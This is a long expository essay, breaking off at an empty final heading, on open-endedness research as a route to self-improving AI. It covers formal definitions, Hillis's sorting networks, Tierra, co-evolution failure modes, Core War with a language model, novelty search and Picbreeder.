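# Open-endedness as a route to self-improving AI: quality-diversity search, co-evolution and their track record

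## What open-endedness means and how to test a claim of self-improvement

A system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new and that an observer can still learn from. Biological evolution is the usual example, and human technology is another. Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated worlds in which programs or virtual creatures evolve, have studied open-endedness for decades, largely because their own worlds kept ceasing to produce anything new. AI researchers have proposed that an open-ended algorithm might keep improving AI systems, perhaps including itself, without people designing each step. Attempts range from sorting programs that evolved against a population of test cases in 1990 to coding agents of 2026 that rewrite their own code.

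Most of these systems descend from evolutionary search. Such a search starts with a population of candidate solutions, say a hundred programs for steering a robot, and an evaluator, which is the test, benchmark or judge that scores them. The search picks parents, usually favoring high scores (selection), and makes altered copies of them by random changes or by mixing two parents (variation). It then scores the copies, replaces some older candidates with them, and repeats the process. Many systems also keep an archive of earlier candidates, from which the search can still pick parents after the population has moved on. An archive is useful because a poor candidate can be a stepping stone, meaning an ancestor of something good. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) gives the example of the microwave oven, which came from radar research and would not have been invented by rewarding engineers for ever faster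 ways of heating food. An objective is deceptive if its score leads the search away from the stepping stones it needs.

Running this loop for longer does not seem to be enough. Turney (2018) argues in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* that variation, heredity and selection are enough for a limited kind of evolution, but not for one that keeps producing creative solutions without stagnating. So researchers need a way to describe what is missing and to recognise it if it appears.

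### A definition built on prediction error

A group at Google DeepMind, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, proposed a formal definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, numbered in order of appearance. An artifact can be a program, an environment, an agent, or a policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its actions). An observer, who may be a person or a predictive model, sees the first t artifacts and then tries to predict a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t,T) is the error of that prediction, on a measure that the observer must fix without knowing anything about the system. Writing E for the average over whatever randomness the artifacts contain, the two requirements are:

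- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)].
- Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)].

The novelty condition holds if, when the observer's knowledge is fixed at any moment, there is always something further ahead that is harder to predict. The learnability condition holds if each extra piece of history makes any given future artifact easier to predict. The system is open-ended for that observer if and only if both conditions hold.

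If an observer who has seen t artifacts predicts the T-th with error ℓ(t,T) = T − t, the system is both novel and learnable. After seeing 10 artifacts, the observer has an error of 10 on the 20th and 20 on the 30th, and the error keeps growing for later artifacts, so the system is novel. After seeing 20 artifacts, the observer's error on the 30th drops from 20 to 10, so the system is learnable.

Hughes and colleagues use two noisy televisions to show what their definition excludes. The first shows static, which is random noise with a fixed distribution. It fails on novelty because once the observer has learned that distribution, only chance remains, and later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. The second television periodically switches to a random channel. Each switch may surprise the observer, but this television fails on learnability because a longer history of channels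 does not help predict the next one.

This filter is weaker than the television examples suggest. A random walk (toss a coin, step left or right, repeat) has exactly the loss T − t, because the best guess for the walker's position at time T is its position at time t, and the average squared error of that guess is T − t. The walk is therefore open-ended by the definition, although it is only a running total of coin tosses. The observer knows the rule from the start, and further observation only provides a more recent position to guess from.

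The definition also sets no minimum on the difference between the losses it compares, so a system can satisfy it forever even after it has, for any practical purpose, stopped producing anything new. One example is the loss ℓ(t,T) = 1 − t/T, which the coin tosses also produce if one divides the walker's position at time T by the square root of T. Once the observer has seen at least one artifact, the error always rises with T and falls with t, so the system passes both tests. An observer who has seen 10 artifacts has an error of 0.5 on the 20th, 0.9 on the 100th and 0.99 on the 1,000th. But the error never reaches 1, so everything after the 1,000th artifact adds at most 0.01. An observer who has seen all the artifacts but the latest has an error of only 1/T on that one, so by the millionth artifact there is practically no surprise left.

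The definition also doesn't require usefulness. Hughes and colleagues let the choice of loss determine what is "interesting", so what counts is whatever the observer has chosen to predict. They give the example of a research student who follows another laboratory's papers, attending to the methods and ignoring the fonts. The definition equally allows an observer who attends to the fonts and ignores the methods, and for that observer a laboratory could be open-ended if its typesetting were inventive enough.

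Whether a system is open-ended therefore depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft might be open-ended for an aerospace engineering student. It would not be for a mouse, which would find the designs novel but learn nothing from them, or for a superintelligent alien, which would understand them all and find none of them new. For AI research, Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers. They suggest measuring novelty and learnability by asking people, using language models as judges, or fitting a predictive model to the artifacts as the system produces them.

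They also separate systems by how long they stay open-ended. A system is infinitely open-ended for an observer if it stays open-ended however long the observer watches, and finitely open-ended if it does so only within some time horizon. For AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world, that horizon is about one month of training, after which novelty starts to level off. The limit can also lie in the observer. Someone reading Wikipedia in a well-chosen order would find it open-ended until their memory filled up. They might then forget what a derivative is and find the article on the chain rule harder than before, so learnability would fail. Nobody has run a system forever, so any claim of infinite open-endedness is an extrapolation.

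### Counting, and creatures that plant themselves

A year earlier, *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) proposed a looser definition, in which a process is open-ended if, at any time, something the observer considers new is still to come. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that counting upward qualifies if each number is a new goal, and so does an agent that aims at higher and higher speeds converging on its own top speed. The definition of Hughes and colleagues excludes counting, because an observer who has learned the rule predicts every later number without error, so none of them is novel. The converging speeds have the same problem as the loss 1 − t/T, in that there is always something new but less and less of it. Sigaud and colleagues say the main limitation of their definition is that it doesn't imply that the agent's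 performance improves, and this is also true of the definition of Hughes and colleagues.

Sigaud and colleagues discuss how to test an actual agent, which is difficult because a strict test would last forever. In a scheme from Cartoni and Baldassarre, the agent first spends a long time in an environment without goals or rewards, then faces tasks from that environment that it could not have known about. Sigaud and colleagues concede that this measures how much the agent has learned, and only indirectly whether it would go on learning. The alternative is to count the new goals that an agent discovers or masters over time and extrapolate the curve. The agent is open-ended if the curve keeps rising, even logarithmically, rather than approaching a ceiling. However, a logarithmic curve flattens so much that over a finite run it can look very similar to one with a ceiling.

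Before either definition, artificial-life researchers had asked the more practical question of what a world needs for evolution in it to continue indefinitely. Soros and Stanley (2014) proposed four conditions in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*.

1. An individual must pass some nontrivial threshold, the minimal criterion, before it can reproduce.
2. The evolution of new individuals must create new ways of passing it, as trees made giraffes possible.
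3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where to interact with the world.
4. The size and complexity of individuals must have no ceiling in principle.

The minimal criterion replaces ranking by score with a threshold. Nobody knows in advance which discoveries will lead to later ones, so a search that ranks candidates against each other risks discarding a promising one. A threshold excludes only trivial candidates. The drawback is that evolution cannot start until somebody has found a first individual that passes.

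Soros and Stanley proposed the four conditions as necessary but left open whether they are sufficient. They tested only the condition about new opportunities, using a simulated world called Chromaria. Its creatures are coloured shapes that start at the centre of a flat world, move about, and get one attempt to plant themselves. A creature succeeds if the colours it senses around it match its own closely enough, and it then eventually reproduces. At the start, only the coloured borders offer suitable spots, but planted creatures stay in place, so their bodies become spots for others. In the control runs, creatures could not sense each other, which removed those extra opportunities. Soros and Stanley did five normal and five control runs for each of two worlds, each lasting 50,000 reproductions.

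Every normal run spread to new places and colours, and no control run did. The average variance in the creatures' positions, which roughly measures how varied their behaviour was, was 1,272.9 in normal runs against 379.8 in control runs in one world, and 1,579.4 against 625.3 in the other. Both differences were statistically significant. The direction of this result was almost guaranteed, because the control removed most of the places where a creature could plant. The result supports the condition in one simple system, Chromaria, but is little evidence of whether Chromaria would have kept producing anything of interest past 50,000 reproductions. The experiment did not test the other three conditions.

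Hughes and colleagues compare their definition with these conditions and treat learnability as a generalisation of the minimal criterion. The two match only loosely, because a minimal criterion affects which individuals in the world reproduce, whereas learnability concerns an outside observer who may have no influence on that world. A researcher who wants to build an open-ended system needs something like the conditions, which are a hypothesis about what causes open-endedness. Checking a claim of open-endedness requires the definition, which describes the observable result.

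### The case for open-ended search

In 2019, before large language models dominated the field, Clune argued for pursuing general AI, by which he roughly meant AI at least as smart as humans, through an AI-generating algorithm. Such an algorithm starts from something simple and learns as much as possible of the rest. He contrasted this with the manual route, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time (he listed dozens) and then face the task of combining them, which he called Herculean. An AI-generating algorithm would need three parts: a search for neural network architectures, a search for learning algorithms, and automatic generation of learning environments. He thought the environments were the hardest and least studied part.

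Clune expected learned components to replace the hand-designed parts of machine learning systems, partly because this had already happened in computer vision. Researchers there spent decades designing feature detectors by hand, but from around 2012 networks that learned their features from data outperformed them. He also cited Richard Sutton's observation that the methods that win in the long run tend to be simple ones that can use enormous amounts of computation.

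Clune's argument from evolution is more distinctive. Darwinian evolution is an unintelligent algorithm that began with simple replicators and eventually produced the human mind, so he regards this as the only approach that we know can work. That seems right as an existence proof, but it is only one example, and it required what he calls "unfathomable amounts of computation". The practical question is whether anyone can work out which ingredients mattered and run them with far less computation.

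Clune argued that the environments should keep changing because an agent in a fixed world eventually runs out of things to learn. No amount of practice at virtual soccer or Go will produce an agent that writes poetry or does science. He also did not think that one could simply optimise for intelligence. Selecting bacteria for their performance on IQ tests would fail because the test gives no signal until something with roughly the mind of a child already exists. For very ambitious goals, the score is also likely to be deceptive. He preferred algorithms that keep inventing challenges together with solutions to them, and he expected general intelligence to emerge eventually as one of the solutions. He wrote that he did not know what reward should guide the part that invents the challenges and had only ideas to try.

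He thought the AI-generating route was somewhat more likely to arrive first, though he was highly uncertain. He expected the manual route to produce the more capable and useful systems in the near to middle term.

Five years later, Hughes and colleagues thought that foundation models had supplied something that had been missing. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data; here it is mostly a language model that writes or edits code. Because it has been trained on a great deal of human writing, it can propose sensible changes to an artifact, where older evolutionary searches made random ones. It can also roughly predict which results a person would find interesting, which partly answers Clune's open question about the reward.

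They also make the larger claim that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. They argue that such a system can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. People, individually and as societies, accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a system that outdoes people across the board must be capable of it too. If discovery counts as one of the tasks, this conclusion is hard to deny in the ordinary sense of "open-ended".

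The claim that open-endedness is essential to superhuman AI is easier to deny under Hughes and colleagues' own definition, because that definition depends on an observer. If a superhuman AI produces work that people cannot follow, its artifacts are no longer learnable for human observers, and so for them the system is not open-ended. Hughes and colleagues treat this as a reason to build systems that help human observers understand their work. That is sensible for safety, but it makes open-endedness "essential" as a design requirement rather than as a consequence of superhuman ability, at least where the observers are human.

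### From the property to the method

Even if the claim is true, it describes what a superhuman AI would do once it existed, and by itself implies nothing about how to build one. A good research chemist keeps producing results that surprise other chemists and that they can learn from, but acquired that ability largely through textbooks and set exercises with known answers. The textbooks did come out of centuries of open-ended science, and the chemist's brain out of evolution. But that open-ended work is already done, and much of its product is in the training data.

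Hughes and colleagues offer an argument for this step. They concede that some body of data would suffice in principle, since any superhuman AI will have consumed some total amount of data by the time it exists, but they doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance. Producing things that are new and learnable for an observer requires constant adjustment to what the observer has already seen, and they argue that this skill comes from experience. A fixed dataset could teach it only by including many clear records of how ideas develop and inventions arise, and people seldom write those processes down in full. They add that high-quality text may soon run out. They conclude that scaling on passively collected data "will soon plateau", and that the fastest path is a system that gathers its own data by making and testing hypotheses, much as scientists do.

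The rival view is that scaling (bigger models, more data, more computing) and ordinary training will be enough. Sutton's observation supports this view at least as well as it supports Clune's, since few methods use extra computing as readily as training a large network. So does computer vision, where the winning networks learned from data in the ordinary way, without any search for novelty. Developers who favor scaling can also go beyond passive data. They can retrain a model on fresh data, including records of its own use, and add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Hughes and colleagues discuss both methods, but they count reinforcement learning among their own paths to open-endedness and see the shifting data as an opportunity for their own approach.

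At that point, both sides could describe the same laboratory and claim it as an example of their own view. They still differ on who should choose the next problem. The rival view holds that people can keep choosing the problems and scores, and that a model trained on enough of them will learn to make discoveries. On the open-ended view, the supply of these problems runs short, so the system has to generate its own and keep stepping stones whose value no current score reflects. Experiments can provide evidence by comparing an open-ended search with plain training or repeated sampling using the same amount of compute, or by removing the archive to see whether anything changes. The definitional claim about superhuman AI does not help predict the results.

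### Three questions for a claim of self-improvement

*Did new artifacts keep coming?* Definitions of open-endedness cover this question. A useful answer includes how long the run lasted, who or what judged the novelty, and whether the process had slowed before the experimenters stopped it. Passing a formal test is only limited evidence of open-endedness. By 2014, an artificial world called Geb was the only one to have qualified as unbounded on a standard statistical test for continuing adaptation. Soros and Stanley still wrote that nobody thought any existing system reproduced the inventiveness of nature.

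*Was there held-out gain, and for how long?* Held-out gain is improvement on tasks that played no part in selecting the candidate. Neither definition requires usefulness, so this question tests for it. It also guards against the inflated scores that any search will produce. If a search scores a thousand equally good candidates on a noisy test and keeps the best, the winner's score will be above average through luck alone. If the test can be exploited, the winner may instead have found a flaw in the evaluator. Only fresh tasks can distinguish these cases from real progress, and a gain means more the further those tasks are from the ones used in the search. Duration matters too, because one would expect ordinary tuning to produce a single jump and then no further gain.

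*Did later versions become better at producing improvements?* A system can meet the other two criteria without doing this. Suppose an agent that rewrites its own code gains one point on fresh tasks for every thousand dollars of computing throughout its run. It improves steadily, but its improvements don't speed up the next ones. The stronger hope is that the improver itself gets better. That hope goes back at least to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself once it had proved the rewrite worthwhile. To check, one could give the first and latest versions the same starting agent and budget, let each try to improve that agent, and compare the results on tasks that neither version has seen.

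## Hosts and parasites in early artificial evolution: Hillis's sorting networks and Tierra

An evolutionary search can keep facing new challenges if the challenges evolve too. In co-evolution, two or more changing populations exert selection pressure on each other, as hosts and parasites do in nature. *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) used co-evolution to search for short sorting networks.

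### Sorting networks and the tests that defeat them

A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons. Each comparison checks the values at two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. For four numbers, five comparisons are enough: positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and finally 2 and 3. If the input is 4, 1, 3, 2, the first two comparisons turn it into 1, 4, 2, 3. The third changes nothing, the fourth gives 1, 3, 2, 4, and the last gives 1, 2, 3, 4.

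Hillis worked on sorting networks for 16 numbers. In 1962 Bose and Nelson found one with 65 comparisons and conjectured that it was the best possible. Others got down to 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969, and later in 1969 Green found one with 60, which was still the record in 1990. Such networks are easy to check, because a network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any sequence of numbers. For 16 inputs there are 65,536 such sequences, and a network that sorts them all is proven correct.

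In the version without parasites, a network's score was the share of sampled inputs it sorted correctly. The better half of the population reproduced, and networks mated with near neighbours on a grid. The best network from runs with 65,536 networks and up to 5,000 generations had 65 comparisons, the same as in 1962. Typically a decent network appeared early, its descendants took over, and progress stopped. By then almost every network passed most of the tests, so the tests no longer separated good networks from slightly better ones.

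Hillis then added a population of parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 inputs, and it scored a point for every input that the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. The four-number network shows why this helps. Without its last comparison, it still sorts 12 of the 16 sequences of zeros and ones, so it would score about 75% on a random sample. Parasites made up of the other four sequences score best against it and multiply, and its score falls towards zero. Parasites gain more from exposing a flaw when more networks share it.

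The best network evolved with parasites had 61 comparisons, one more than Green's. Runs with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, whereas runs with parasites were still changing after tens of thousands.

This is a real improvement on a problem that people had worked hard on, but Hillis gave the search a head start by starting the population with the 32 comparisons that begin most of the best known networks. He also set the minimum length at 60, so the search could match Green's record but could beat it only if a network included a comparison that did nothing.

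The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from evolving the tests. Hillis reports the best network for each method, but not the number of runs or the spread of results. Parasites also reduced the computation needed for each generation, since a few hard tests could replace many easy ones, and this made longer runs practical. Hillis had tried changing the tests over time, or from place to place, without evolving them, but he gives no figures for either, so changing the tests may have been enough.

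### Tierra

Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes Tierra, a simulated computer with no task or score for the programs in it and a memory of about 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with a single 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. The system gives each program a slice of processor time in turn and occasionally flips bits at random. When the memory is about 80% full, the system starts removing programs, beginning with those that are old or make many errors. A program cannot overwrite another program's memory, but it can read that memory and run the code in it.

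A random change to ordinary machine code almost always breaks it, so Ray designed a language that tolerates such changes better. It has only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses. To jump to another piece of code, a program gives a short pattern, and the system searches nearby code for the complementary pattern.

A parasite can arise from one flipped bit that turns the pattern marking the copying routine into the one marking the end of the program. The program then measures its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lacks the copying routine. The offspring cannot reproduce alone, but if a full-length program is close by, the parasite's search for the missing pattern finds the neighbour's copying routine, and the parasite runs that. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

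What followed, over about a billion instructions, was a series of adaptations to other programs:

- Hosts of 79 instructions resisted the parasites and dominated for long periods.
- Parasites of 51 instructions got round that resistance.
- Hyper-parasites of 80 instructions captured the processor of any parasite that ran their code, so that it copied the hyper-parasite from then on. The parasites died out.
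- Social programs of 61 instructions could reproduce only beside similar neighbours, which passed execution on to them.
- Cheaters of 27 instructions sat between the social programs and intercepted execution as it passed.

Ray had designed none of these. They look like stepping stones, since capturing a parasite's processor has no benefit until there are parasites. In a separate trial with mutation switched off, he started with 20 sizes of host. After 30 million instructions, 8 sizes remained, but when he added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 remained, including the parasite. As with the sorting networks, parasites seem to have stopped one type from taking over.

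Tierra also partly evolved its own means of variation. Parasites copied code inaccurately and moved pieces of it between programs, and Ray found that once a community was complex enough, evolution continued without random bit flips. He had not worked out the mechanism, and he did not measure whether it made later improvements come faster.

Ray calls the evolution open-ended and reports no point at which new kinds stopped appearing, but he does record several plateaus. When small programs had the advantage, the programs in each run shrank to a limit of 22, 27 or 30 instructions and stayed there however long he let the run continue. The 22-instruction program needed 146 processor cycles to copy itself, compared with 839 for the ancestor. When size brought no advantage, programs stayed at around 80 instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Within another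 one or two million, they jumped to lengths of about 400 to 800. No community had left that range by the end of the longest such run, at 2.86 billion executed instructions, although the dominant sizes within it kept changing.

Ray's counts suggest that novelty slowed without stopping. One run of 526 million instructions produced 366 different program sizes, about 0.7 per million instructions, and another of 2.56 billion produced 1,180, about 0.46 per million. But these were separate runs, and a program of a new size does not necessarily behave in a new way. The one program Ray examined from the end of a run of 15 billion instructions copied three instructions per pass through its copying loop, while the ancestor copied one. This made copying more efficient, but it was not a new relationship between programs, like parasitism or cheating.

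### Comparison with the fossil record

Counting sizes is a crude way to detect evolutionary progress. Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, used statistics that apply equally to programs and fossils. They assumed that useful innovations last, so they gave every kind a counter that goes up by one for each unit of time the kind exists. If three families of animals have lasted 5, 10 and 15 million years, the total activity is 30, the diversity is 3, and the mean activity is 10.

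Useless ones can also last by luck. To measure how much activity luck alone would produce, the group ran a "neutral" copy of each artificial world, which had the same rates of reproduction and mutation but picked at random which individuals reproduced or died. Only activity above the level in the neutral copy counts as adaptation. In the fossil record, total activity rose over time. It did not rise in Bugs, an artificial world whose agents forage for resources, or in Evita, one whose programs copy themselves much as Tierra's do.

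A year later, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, added a measure of new activity, which tracks kinds that have just lasted long enough that luck is unlikely to explain their survival. They sorted evolving systems into three classes. In the lowest class, nothing adaptive happens. In the "bounded" class, new adaptive kinds keep arriving but the number existing at once stays limited. In the "unbounded" class, that number also keeps growing. Two fossil data sets, one of 7,111 families and one of 3,358 marine animal families, were classed as unbounded. Echo, John Holland's artificial world in which agents fight, trade and mate, never rose above the bounded class at any setting. Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system of the time would. Geb, the artificial world mentioned earlier, later passed this test.

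These results don't settle the question for Tierra, because Evita was designed to block parasitism, which had driven most of what was interesting in Tierra, and Echo is a different kind of world. Bedau and colleagues also acknowledge that their fossil result exaggerates the growth in diversity, because recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones.

Bedau and colleagues call diversity unbounded only if it grows at least in proportion to time in the long run. Logarithmic growth therefore counts as bounded, although Sigaud and colleagues would accept it as open-ended. A world with limited room, where better kinds replace worse ones forever, is also bounded. The Echo result therefore shows that the number of coexisting kinds did not keep growing, but Echo may still have kept producing new adaptations.

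### How co-evolution fails

In co-evolution, a candidate's score depends on its current opponents, so the score can rise without the candidate getting better. Cartlidge (2004) traces several failures to this in *Rules of Engagement*.

Cycling is the easiest to illustrate. Suppose a population learns to play rock, paper, scissors, and each new champion is the strategy that beats the last one. The champions are rock, paper, scissors, then rock again. A graph of results against current opponents would show constant success, because every champion beats its predecessor. Yet the fourth champion is identical to the first. According to *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), a study from Italy's National Research Council, early attempts to evolve competing robots consistently ended in cycling. The robots improved at first, then abandoned and rediscovered the same strategies.

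Disengagement occurs when one side wins so completely that there are no differences in score for selection to act on. If every parasite in the sorting experiment held only inputs that no network could yet sort, all networks would score zero, and the better half would be chosen at random. If the networks sorted every input, the parasites would likewise be chosen at random. Either way, both populations would drift.

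In mediocre stability, neither side gains on the other and both stay weak. Two chess players who only play each other might settle into patterns of play that neither has a reason to change, even though a good outsider would beat them both. Cartlidge also lists over-specialisation, where a candidate does well against its usual opponents but fails against slightly different ones.

Cartlidge proposed reduced virulence as a remedy for disengagement. A parasite scores highest when it beats many of its hosts but not all of them, so selection can still act on differences between hosts. He reports that this kept hosts and parasites engaged in both simple and complex problems, and that combining it with methods for preserving diversity also counteracted mediocre stability and over-specialisation.

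The usual remedy for cycling is to test strategies against an archive of past opponents. If the archive holds one each of rock, paper and scissors, every move wins once, loses once and draws once, so switching moves gains nothing. An archive can lead to progress only in games where some strategy does well against most of it, and rock-paper-scissors has no such strategy. *The challenge of accurate evaluation* describes a related method, Pareto co-evolution, which treats each opponent as a separate objective. It would keep all three moves, because none of them does at least as well as another against every opponent.

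The Italian group compared four methods on simulated predator and prey robots, three of which used archives. The fourth method, Generalist, trains a robot against 10 opponents, then keeps it only if it outperforms an existing robot against all 80. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* reports that all four methods eventually produced global progress, meaning improvement against opponents in general and not just those already met. Generalist, one of the group's own methods, did best. Its 80 opponents help decide which robots survive, so doing well against them doesn't show improvement against unseen opponents. Matches against opponents from independent runs are a better check, and the group used them to estimate global progress.

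### Core War with a language model

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), from MIT and the company Sakana AI, returned to battling programs in *Digital Red Queen*. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share one memory and try to crash each other. Ray had thought that Core War programs were unlikely to evolve. He estimated that one version of the language had about 100 billion possible instructions, counting the numbers built into each one, compared with 32 in Tierra. Others later evolved warriors through random changes, though mostly for small memories. Kumar and colleagues instead had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI language model, write and modify the warriors.

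Evolving against a single opponent produced specialists. Kumar and colleagues ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors, and for 96.3% of them, at least one evolved warrior won or drew. The average evolved warrior won or drew against only 27.9% of the 294, though the model's unaided attempts did far worse, beating 1.7%.

The main experiment uses a form of self-play, in which a learner competes against its own earlier versions. Each round evolves a new warrior against previous champions, which stay fixed. Over 96 runs, champions from later rounds did better on average against 317 warriors written by people. Each run evolved against only one initial opponent and its own champions, so this is close to a gain on held-out opponents, though within the same game. Evolving against the last ten champions instead of only the last one cut the number of rock-paper-scissors triples,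 where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, by 77%.

Average performance against human-written warriors rose even when each round kept only one past champion as an opponent, so cycling and progress can coexist. But every round also began its search from all the earlier champions, so these runs still used old warriors as parents after dropping them as opponents. The single-opponent searches lasted only one round, so some of the advantage of later rounds may come from searching for longer.

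Novelty declined as the warriors improved. Champions from different runs became more alike in how they fared against human-written opponents, although their code stayed as varied as before. Within each run, behaviour changed less from round to round. Kumar and colleagues expected some slowing within runs, because each new champion is a smaller share of a growing set of opponents. Keeping every past opponent prevents cycling, but it therefore also weakens the pressure to change. The language model stayed the same, so later rounds started from better warriors but had no better means of improving them.

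## Novelty search and Picbreeder

In Tierra and in Hillis's experiment, novelty was a by-product of competition between programs. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) rewarded it directly. Their method, novelty search, scores each candidate only on how much its behaviour differs from that of other candidates, not on how close it comes to the goal. They argued that on some problems this finds a solution sooner than selecting for progress towards the goal.

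### A maze with misleading dead ends

Their first test used a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steers the robot, using six sensors that measure the distance to nearby walls and four that work as a compass towards the exit. The obvious score is how close the robot is to the exit when its time runs out. But some dead ends stop just short of the exit, while the real route passes through places that are further away. A robot stuck in one of these dead ends therefore scores better than one partway along the real route. The objective is deceptive because selection keeps the stuck robot and discards the one on the real route.

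Novelty search first reduces each candidate to a behaviour descriptor, a few numbers that record what the candidate did and not how well it did it. In the maze, these are the coordinates of the place where the robot ends up. The novelty score is the candidate's average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the candidate's descriptor, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k descriptors closest to x, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier candidates that were novel when they appeared. The experimenter chooses k.

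Suppose the descriptor is a single number, k is 2, and the stored behaviours are 0, 1 and 5. A candidate at 6 is 1 away from 5 and 5 away from 1, so it scores 3. A candidate at 0.5 is 0.5 away from both 0 and 1, so it scores 0.5. The search breeds from the candidate at 6. Once 6 is in the archive too, a second candidate at 6 has neighbours at distances 0 and 1 and scores only 0.5. In the same way, a dead end in the maze stops scoring well once a few robots have ended there.

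### The maze and walking experiments

Lehman and Stanley ran novelty search and fitness search (selection by closeness to the goal) with the same algorithm, NEAT. NEAT starts with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections as they evolve. A third version picked parents at random. They ran each version 40 times on each of two mazes.

On the easier maze, novelty search and fitness search both succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and fitness search needed 56,334. On the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. Fitness search, which used distance to the exit as its measure, succeeded in 3, no better than choosing parents at random, which succeeded in 4.

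In the second test, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. The descriptor recorded its position once a second. Over 50 runs of each method, robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, with a best of 13.7 metres, while those from fitness search averaged 2.88 metres, with a best of 6.8 metres. More than 40% of the fitness runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps.

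In both tests, though, the descriptor recorded something closely tied to the goal. The exit is one possible end position, so a search that keeps filling an enclosed maze with new end positions is likely to reach it. On an open floor, walking further than every earlier robot always counts as new. So although novelty search did not use the objective, it still relied on Lehman and Stanley's knowledge of the problem. The walking result may also depend on the set-up. In *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, a student project and therefore weak evidence, fitness search beat novelty search by a wide margin in every experiment.

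### Where novelty search gets lost

When people choose the descriptor, they can choose a bad one, and a large space of behaviours may offer endless ways to be new without being useful. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two outer walls from the harder maze, so that robots could score as novel by stopping at slightly different points in the empty space outside. Novelty search solved this maze in only 5 of 100 runs and fitness search in 2, a difference that was not statistically significant.

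A long descriptor did less harm. With the walls back in place, Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, for a descriptor of 400 numbers, and novelty search did about as well as before. They attribute this to NEAT starting with small networks, which tend to produce simple, regular behaviour, so the search reaches the countless erratic variants late. But the walls also limited the range of all 400 numbers.

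Crude descriptors often worked too. When Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into a four-by-four grid and recorded only the robot's final square, the search still solved the maze but took about three times as long. When they used the robot's final distance from the exit as the descriptor, the search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. That descriptor treats robots in different parts of the maze as identical if they are equally far from the exit, so a robot on the right route may not count as new. Success seems to depend on whether the descriptor distinguishes the stepping stones from one another. On an unfamiliar problem, nobody knows what the stepping stones are, which was the reason for abandoning the objective.

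Lehman and Stanley did not claim that novelty search always works, and suggested adding a minimal criterion to exclude pointless novelty or rewarding novelty and fitness together. *Evolutionary Algorithms using Combined Objective and Novelty*, another student project, reports that combining the two beat using either alone in mazes without outer walls. MAP-Elites, a later method, keeps the best performer for each kind of behaviour, and some later systems ask a language model what is interesting.

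Novelty search can also succeed at finding new behaviors that aren't interesting. Lehman and Stanley point out that a maze robot can go on forever finding slightly different places to stop. Each is new by the novelty score, but a person watching would soon lose interest.

### Breeding pictures

On the website Picbreeder, people decided what was interesting. Secretan, Beato and colleagues describe it in *Picbreeder* as an online community whose members evolve images and can build on each other's work. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that after seven years it had over 1,000 users and almost 10,000 images.

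A small neural network draws each image. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's brightness or colour. Its neurons apply functions such as sine waves, which produce repetition, and bell curves, which produce symmetry. A visitor sees 15 images and picks one or more as parents, and NEAT fills the next screen with altered copies. Visitors can publish images they like for others to breed from.

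One of Picbreeder's best-known images is a skull that took 74 generations to evolve. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether a direct search could rediscover the skull and five other Picbreeder images. They used the same software but replaced the visitor's choices with a score for similarity to the target image. They ran the search 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations per run, with 150 candidates per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15.

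| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful direct runs (of 20) | Connections in the original network | Average connections in successful direct runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | 12 | none |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | 75 | none |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | 57 | none |

Woolley and Stanley blame the objective. The early ancestors of the eye image look nothing like an eye, so a search that selects for similarity discards them, and a more accurate measure of similarity would give them even lower scores. They add that the direct search produced larger networks because it built its images piece by piece.

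But Picbreeder's visitors had to find something worth publishing, whereas the direct search had to find one particular image. This difference matters even for the target called Simple, a randomly generated image from the first generation with no stepping stones behind it. The successful direct runs still needed 3,774 generations on average to match it. Woolley and Stanley say that a person trying to breed the skull again from scratch would find it virtually impossible. They argue that researchers should value an evolutionary system for regularly producing interesting things, not for repeating one result. That is a sensible standard for open-endedness, but it doesn't help someone who needs a specific result.

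### The case against objectives

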